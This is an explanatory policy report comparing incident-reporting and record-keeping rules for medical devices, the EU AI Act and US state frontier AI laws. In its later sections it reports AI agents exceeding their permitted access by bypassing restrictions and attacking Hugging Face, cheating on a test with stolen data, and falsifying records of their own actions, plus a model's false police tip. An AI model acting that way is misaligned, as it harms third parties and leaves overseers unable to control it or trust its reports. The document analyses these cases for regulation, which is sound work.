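The FDA also orders manufacturers to track some devices to the individual patient. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Tracking*, it can do this for implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year, life-supporting devices used outside hospitals, and devices whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. Tracking was automatically required for certain devices from August 1993, but since February 1998 it has been required only when the FDA orders it. The maker of a tracked implant has 10 working days to answer an FDA request for the device's identifier and the patient's name and address, unless the patient has refused to release them. Tracking normally ends when a surgeon removes the implant or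 the patient dies.

Injury reports tell the FDA when to start looking. The first reporting rule, in September 1984, bound only manufacturers and importers. A hospital that suspected a Therac-25 overdose had no duty to tell anyone, and the FDA first learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. The 1990 Act extended the duty to hospitals. The main deadlines, most of which appear in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, run from the day the organization becomes aware of the event:

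| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
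| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

The malfunction duty makes near-miss reporting compulsory, because a manufacturer must tell the FDA about a dangerous fault even if it has hurt nobody. But the 30-day limit is so lenient that even OpenAI's slow notice to Services Australia about the Medicare breach might have met it.

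### The metal hips

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The implant's metal ball turned inside a metal cup. DePuy relied on its similarity to older artificial hips instead of testing it in a clinical trial.

Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, which normally requires premarket approval, but the law of 1976 let high-risk types already on the market continue through clearance until the FDA called for full applications. In 2005, the FDA had still not done so for these hips. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 228 class III clearances in the fiscal years 2003 to 2007, so the hips were not a rare exception. Researchers later traced the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL through 95 earlier devices, including some metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because of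 poor results.

In some patients the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace the joint. The clearest warnings came from countries with a national register of hip operations. A register records the model each patient receives and any repeat operation, so analysts can compare failure rates between models. Australia's register showed an unusually high rate for the ASR in 2007. DePuy withdrew it there in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. By then about 93,000 people around the world had received an ASR hip. The United States had no comparable national register, and hips were not among the implants that the FDA had ordered makers to track.

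The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until February 2016, more than five years after the recall. No such hip with that approval is now sold in the United States.

A trial before sale would not necessarily have caught the problem, because failures built up over several years and a two-year trial of a few hundred patients could have found too few to cause alarm. The Australian register worked because it covered thousands of ordinary patients and distinguished one model from another. It still needed time, and surgeons in other countries continued to implant the hip after the first warning. AI developers can collect data on use much faster than a hip register, so they could in principle detect a faulty version in days if the records identify the version and someone compares them.

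### What the FDA doesn't learn

Most clearances still involve no clinical trial. The FDA has said it asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions on this route. This is reasonable for many simple devices, but it makes reports after sale much more important, and those reports have serious gaps.

In 1989 congressional auditors testified that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals, as Leveson and Turner recount. Hospitals had no duty to report them then, so the figure doesn't measure the present system. Even with that duty, an injury can go unreported if nobody recognizes what has happened. After the first Tyler overdose, the doctor who examined the patient suspected nothing worse than an electric shock.

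For about two decades the FDA let certain manufacturers file summaries of injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records before choosing a stapler would have missed nearly all of these reports. In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and released about 5.7 million old reports. Manufacturers can still summarize many malfunctions instead of reporting each one, but those summaries are now public.

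Summaries were practical because a regulator can receive more reports of familiar faults than it can handle. One Therac-25 clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that AI reporting should at first be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest, which would keep the volume manageable. But the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" error looked like another routine stoppage until people understood the injuries. A narrow reporting duty would miss such a fault unless developers also had to keep and review records of minor faults.

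### Approving changes in advance

The FDA designed its reviews for products that stay much the same after sale. A maker that significantly changes a device must generally apply again, which would be slow and expensive for software that developers retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorized predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA approves a set of future changes together with the original device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025.

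FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. Take an invented program that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

1. **The planned changes.** The maker will retrain the program on images from new scanner models, but its purpose will remain the same.
2. **The method.** The maker specifies how it will collect the images, which test set it will use and what score a new version must reach, for instance at least 95% of bleeds found on every scanner model. If a version fails, the maker doesn't release it.
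3. **The impact assessment.** The maker explains what could go wrong, such as better results on new scanners at the expense of old ones, and how its tests would detect this.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release each version that passes, but it must go back to the FDA if it wants the program to detect tumours as well. Both approved and cleared devices can have such a plan. The 2022 law also limits the kind of drift that the metal hips illustrate, by requiring a competitor that seeks clearance by similarity to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker has since changed under the plan.

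If an AI developer committed to tests and pass marks before it knew the results, a regulator would not have to examine every update, and the developer couldn't lower the standard to suit a disappointing version. Investigators would also have a dated series of versions, each with its test results.

The method works best when the product has one job and a measurable right answer. A general-purpose model has neither, and an update can improve one behaviour while damaging another that nobody planned to test. In the invented rent case, the February update could have passed every test in such a plan unless the developer had included a test with altered bank details.

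## Logs and technical files under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies much of the method of medical device law to AI. The provider of a "high-risk" system must write a technical file before sale, build in logging, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. Paying someone's bills is not a listed use, so these rules would not have covered the agent that misdirected the tenant's rent. The EU postponed most of the rules in July 2026, so companies don't have to follow those yet.

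### The technical file and the check before sale

Article 11 requires the provider to complete the technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions;
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
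- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the changes the provider makes during the system's lifetime.

In the rent case, such a file would have covered the February update. Smaller companies may use a simplified version of the file. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendments extend this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to €150 million. Many makers of hiring tools will qualify, although a small vendor's tool can still rank thousands of applicants.

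Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. A year after an accident, investigators might therefore be able to read how the designers meant the system to behave but have no record of what it did. By comparison, US brokers must keep every order ticket for three years.

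Articles 19 and 26 also cover only the logs under a company's control, which leaves a gap when the system runs on another company's model. Suppose a small vendor sells a hiring tool that sends each CV to a large developer's model. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The model developer is neither, so these articles do not oblige it to keep the model's chain of thought. Article 25 requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and the European Union added fines in 2026 for companies that fail to do so. The vendor could use that agreement to secure the logs, but it would have to think to ask for them.

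Before sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself and signs a declaration, and nobody outside the company has to read the file. The provider of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if it has applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, that assessor is the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale.

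The Act therefore ensures that evidence exists before release, but for most systems it doesn't ensure that anyone independent examines it. Before clearing a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration at least reviews the manufacturer's comparison of it with a device already on the market.

### What two compliant logs would contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The provider must design the logs to record events relevant to recognizing risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The general rule does not specify which fields to log, but Article 12 requires at least four entries for remote biometric identification (recognizing people, typically at a distance, by comparing them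 with a database).

In this hypothetical example, two AI systems are new in 2028. The first uses cameras above a passport queue to compare travellers' faces with a watchlist. It flags a man, and two officers confirm the match and detain him, but he is the wrong person. The second ranks 300 applicants for a job. A woman ranked 212th suspects that it marked her down for a career break.

| | Border camera: required entries | Hiring tool: a log the vendor might defend |
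|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each use, here 06:00 to 14:00 | Date and time of the ranking |
| Data consulted | Which watchlist the system checked | Vacancy number |
| Input | The camera image that led to the match | Applicant number, without the CV |
| People involved | The officers who verified the match | None |
| Other entries | None on the list | Score, rank and error messages |

Investigators could use the border log to find out who approved the match and which picture they relied on. But the four entries do not include the similarity score, the threshold for raising an alert, the software version or the watchlist photograph. If someone had lowered the threshold that morning to catch more people, the entries would be the same. The list is only a minimum, so a regulator could argue that the general rule also requires some of these details.

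The list also doesn't cover faces that produced no match. If the system had failed to match the wanted man, the required log would contain no picture of him. Logging unmatched faces would mean storing the face of every traveller, so the legislators had a good reason to require records only of matches. Two other exclusions are harder to see from Article 12 alone. The four entries don't apply to a passport gate that only checks a traveller's face against her own passport, because that isn't remote biometric identification. And national or EU law can waive the requirement for two people to verify a match at the border.

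The hiring log shows that the tool ranked the woman 212th, but not why. The Commission's overview of the Act uses hiring to explain why rules are needed, and says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. To find out in her case, investigators would need her CV as the tool received it, the employer's settings and the same version of the model. They could then remove the career break and see whether her rank changed. They would also want the scores of similar applicants. Article 12 doesn't clearly require the records needed for this test. If she complains eight months later, the vendor and the employer may both have deleted even this log.

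An inspector could check the border log against the list in minutes. The inspector could fault the hiring log only by persuading the vendor, and perhaps a court, that the missing CV was "relevant". Under the general rule, though, a vendor whose product fails in a new way can't excuse itself by pointing to a short list of fields.

### Incident reports and the rule against altering the system

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan in the technical file. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template for this plan. The 2026 amendments instead require it to publish only guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

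If something goes badly wrong, the provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The man's detention and a discriminatory ranking could both fall under the last category. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the latest dates for a report, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

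- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning broadly a breach that harms people in several countries;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link sooner, and may send an incomplete report first. These deadlines start only when the company notices the incident. The weeks before Anthropic discovered its model's false police tip, for example, would not have counted. With the hiring tool, the vendor could hardly recognize discrimination without comparing applicants, so a log with too little detail would delay both the report and the explanation.

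After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay and correct the fault. But Article 73 requires it to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. If the hiring vendor retrained its tool to see whether that removed the bias, and overwrote the old version, nobody could reproduce the woman's ranking. The rule is easy for the vendor to follow, because it only has to give notice and doesn't need the authorities' consent.

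However, Article 73 restricts investigations, so it may not cover a routine update or an emergency repair. When OpenAI re-imaged compromised machines after the July attacks, it was containing an intrusion, and the machines were arguably not part of the AI system. The article also doesn't stop logs from expiring during an inquiry. It addresses only the provider, so an employer that deletes its hiring logs after six months would not break it. Requiring both the provider and the employer to copy the system and suspend log deletion as soon as they suspect a serious incident would close most of these gaps.

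The threshold for reporting is also uncertain. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes broad industry criticism that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves many terms vague or undefined. The academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how companies could judge uniformly whether an incident is serious. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Its announcement, *AI Act* (2025), says that reports should help detect risks early and enable quick action. The guidance was legally due in August 2025, but the Commission had still not issued a final version by late July 2026.

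### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A model such as GPT or Claude has no single purpose, so the Act regulates the model directly. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model and to give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

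Neither article requires activity logs or sets a retention period for transcripts. This is a serious omission, because developers found many of the 2026 incidents in old transcripts.

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a Model Report before they release a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks the company assessed and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can look at the model's behaviour as well as the company's summary.

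The AI Office must receive the report by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't have to wait for approval. This pre-deployment obligation works by making the company write down its reasoning, so that if the model later causes harm, investigators can compare what happened with what the company had expected.

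The Code also requires signatories to keep:

- descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release;
- records of a serious incident for at least five years.

Its deadlines for reporting incidents match those in Article 73, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a company's model, counted from when the company learns of the model's involvement. The company must describe the chain of events and include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, as well as any related pattern of near misses. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

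A company that had deleted its transcripts would struggle to write that analysis, so the Code gives signatories an indirect reason to keep them. It does not require them to keep transcripts of ordinary use in case an incident emerges later. Signatories report incidents to authorities, who may not be the victims. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, five days after its staff documented the incident, but the Code would not have required it to warn the health agency directly.

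According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for each systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In June 2026, OpenAI's incident leaders failed to grasp what their on-call staff had found. A named owner for that risk might have helped more than another log.

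Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a company's own tests. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion may apply to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that OpenAI had to report it. If the duty to report applies only when a released model takes part, an identical attack by research models alone could go unreported.

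### What applies in December 2026

The law that postponed the high-risk rules is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the following dates, together with the parts of the Act it left unchanged:

| Duty or power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation and incident reports for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
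| Commission fines for breaking those duties | Available since 2 August 2026 |
| Technical files, logging and log retention for listed uses, such as hiring and border control | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

It is hard to name a provider that must report under Article 73 today. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates the monitoring and reporting duties from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus left that date in place but postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. It also exempts most systems sold before the new dates, unless the provider significantly changes their design afterwards.

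Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models began on that date. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Omnibus also generally lets the AI Office order a company that builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, to retain all the data and documents needed to check its compliance. Investigators could use this power immediately, but it can protect logs from deletion only if they still exist when the AI Office learns that it needs them.

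The technical standards meant to specify Article 12's requirements in more detail are late. Harmonised standards are written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The unfinished work includes a European draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO and the IEC have also been developing an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European bodies planned to adopt. For now, the vendor of the hiring tool has no official list of fields to log. The Commission hasn't yet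 requested any standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

### Cost, vagueness and delay

In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed a pause in the duties for high-risk systems.

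The companies' best argument was that they could not build to standards that did not exist. A provider that guessed might have to redesign its logs when the standard appeared. The Omnibus largely accepts this. It cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay, and warns of a significant increase in costs. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. A vendor with hundreds of customers could easily afford that, but a start-up with several products might not. The postponement gives companies more time to prepare but does not make the duties much cheaper. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

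Civil society groups objected to the delay itself. In November 2025 more than 120 organizations and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms, calling it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. A year later, according to Uuk, campaigners were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The exemption for older systems strengthens their case. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the logging rules. This resembles the exemption that kept outdated flight recorders in new Boeing 737s. AI products change more often than aircraft, so many will lose the exemption sooner, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to put off significant improvements.

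The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments, argued that this would give companies legal certainty, while final cut-off dates would ensure that the rules applied eventually. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but if the logging standard is late again, they will have to start keeping logs in December 2027 without it.

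## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed the first US laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The largest of these companies must publish their safety plans, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report a few kinds of serious incident. The laws require them to keep very few records. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill that would have made developers keep detailed records of their safety tests, but it repealed that requirement before it took effect.

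### Who the laws cover and what they require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the template for the New York and Illinois laws. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

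Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer doesn't need an office in any of the three states to be covered, because the laws apply to models that people there can use.

The threshold is convenient because a company can estimate its computing total before training, but the total is only a rough guide to danger. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's small models and may well fall below the threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition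 would burden fairly harmless models. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

All three laws are built around "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A large frontier developer must:

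- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks, including those from its internal use of models, and then follow it;
- publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
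- report critical safety incidents.

The transparency report is the only safety evidence the laws require at release, and the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after it has facts to reasonably believe so |
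| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The Attorney General of each state can seek penalties under these laws only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the laws set no penalty if they don't. From January 2027, New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement that names their owners and contact people but contains no safety evidence.

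### What a developer has to keep

SB 53's one retention rule applies to redacted documents. When a developer publishes a document under the Act, it may redact passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a developer runs 400 safety tests on a model, publishes a 60-page summary and redacts two paragraphs about biological weapons, SB 53 requires it to keep those two paragraphs. This rule doesn't apply if the developer redacts nothing. In either case, SB 53 doesn't expressly stop the developer from deleting the 400 sets of results, the transcripts and the tested version of the model the next day.

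The Act gives developers some indirect reasons to keep more records. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to show with test results. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, so a promise in a framework to keep logs is binding. But each developer writes its own framework and can remove the promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

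Even the requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years may carry no penalty. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Failing to keep the unredacted text is not on that list, or on the corresponding lists in New York and Illinois. US securities brokers, by contrast, commit a violation if they fail to keep a required record.

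New York's original bill was much stricter. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records and a full copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

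Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026. The amending law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one closely based on California's. The new text, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same five-year rule on redacted information. It omits the original's clause on keeping test records and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

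Lawmakers probably dropped the record-keeping clause because they wanted New York's law to match California's. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the RAISE Act as harmonizing directly with California's rules instead of adding to a patchwork, and California had no such clause. But harmonizing the laws does not seem to have required dropping it, since a developer that kept its test records for New York could still have complied with California's SB 53.

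The clause would have covered only tests for critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so it would hardly have applied to a test on altered bank details in the rent case. The developer would not have had to keep the version of the model it tested, so a third party repeating the procedure might not have gotten the same result. Still, investigators could have seen what the company looked for, how it looked and what it found, which they can't reliably learn from a summary.

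New York had taken the clause almost word for word from SB 1047, a California bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill, which the California legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and would have required annual independent audits as well as the test records. It also would have imposed something close to a duty of traceability, requiring developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be accurately attributed to that model. Because the bill exempted a model's own training and reasonable evaluation from this duty, it probably would not have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents.

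Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He did not object to the requirement that developers keep test records. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 around transparency and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 still selects companies by computing power and size, but it drops the requirement to keep test records.

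### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

California's law was the only one in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider all three laws together, because they define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

1. access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without authorization and resulting in death or bodily injury;
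2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three all require actual harm, and the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It is therefore excluded, even though the agents' conduct resembles two dangers listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. OpenAI could have lost control of all of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack without having to report it as a loss of control.

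That leaves deception, where every part of the definition must apply at once.

Arnold and Llerena find it arguable whether the agents used deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to cheat on its test. But they may have been using every available means to solve their tasks, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, which makes it considerably easier to argue that the incident meets this part of the definition.

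The behaviour must occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so it had invited them to hack, but it had not designed the test to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and it seems the easiest of the three to establish.

Arnold and Llerena think a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Greater hacking ability raises the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was far from causing mass injury. However, the definition requires evidence of increased risk, which can exist even when losses are small. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, which is surely some evidence of what a similar group might do to a hospital. A lawyer could argue either side in good faith,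 and OpenAI would have been the first to decide.

Several other incidents of 2026 would be even less likely to qualify. The false police tip could have misled detectives, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that existing US rules apply mainly to particular kinds of harm. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour has caused no such harm.

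Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. A company owes a report only once it has established, or at least has grounds to believe, that a model deceived its developer or that an event points to greater danger. But someone usually has to investigate to find that out. They argue that the report should prompt the investigation. The falsified records support their argument, because the best public evidence of deception came from a review that OpenAI chose to commission after the attack.

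New York and Illinois reduce the problem slightly by starting the 72 hours when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, even without proof. But those facts must still cover every part of the definition, and a developer that never searches its transcripts may never have them.

The New York bill of June 2025 would have made the decision easier. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of a technical control, and the attack involved both. The developer would still have needed "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but would not have had to show deception.

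If the attack did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering its role in the attack. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to. None of the laws requires developers to attach logs, preserve evidence or find the root cause, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to provide a root-cause analysis.

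### Why the duty is narrow, and how to widen it

California's legislature wrote in its findings that it limited the law because it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and because targeted rules should balance the benefits of AI against its risks. It added that weaker models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cites, similarly recommends weighing innovation against safeguards. The legislature also exempted incident reports from public records requests because it worried that publishing them could threaten public safety.

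These findings better explain why the law covers few companies than why it covers few incidents. A narrow definition of an incident does keep the number of reports manageable and limits how often a company must make a legal judgement within 72 hours. After the veto of SB 1047, lawmakers also had reason to keep the bill modest. Even the weaker laws have opponents. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, complaining that such policies create "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements.

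Arnold and Llerena reply that a report of a few lines costs very little, so it can cover many more events. They would keep narrow categories for disclosures that take real work. Their proposals are to:

- require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt;
- treat deception as sufficient for a report but not necessary;
- include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security;
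- cover unreleased models, which developers often run with fewer safeguards than their public ones;
- let an agency adjust the definition by regulation and investigate when it needs more detail.

Their fuller report would cover how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards were off, how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and when it planned to restart. OpenAI later answered some of these questions voluntarily in its technical report, including the one about earlier incidents, where it disclosed what its staff had noticed on 27 June. Requiring an answer to that question would have been valuable because the outside review did not cover June.

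To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. They suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, and that the law could let them combine and anonymize those events. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Current laws require companies to summarize only the assessments they have done, so without such standards a company might do fewer or weaker ones.

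Companies would need a much tighter definition of "unexpected behaviour" before they could apply it, because agents often do unexpected things, as METR's collection of 44 incidents illustrates. The simplest proposal is to remove the requirement that a loss of control cause injury before it must be reported. This could cover the Hugging Face attack without making every odd transcript reportable. Lawmakers would still need to define loss of control, which none of the three laws does.

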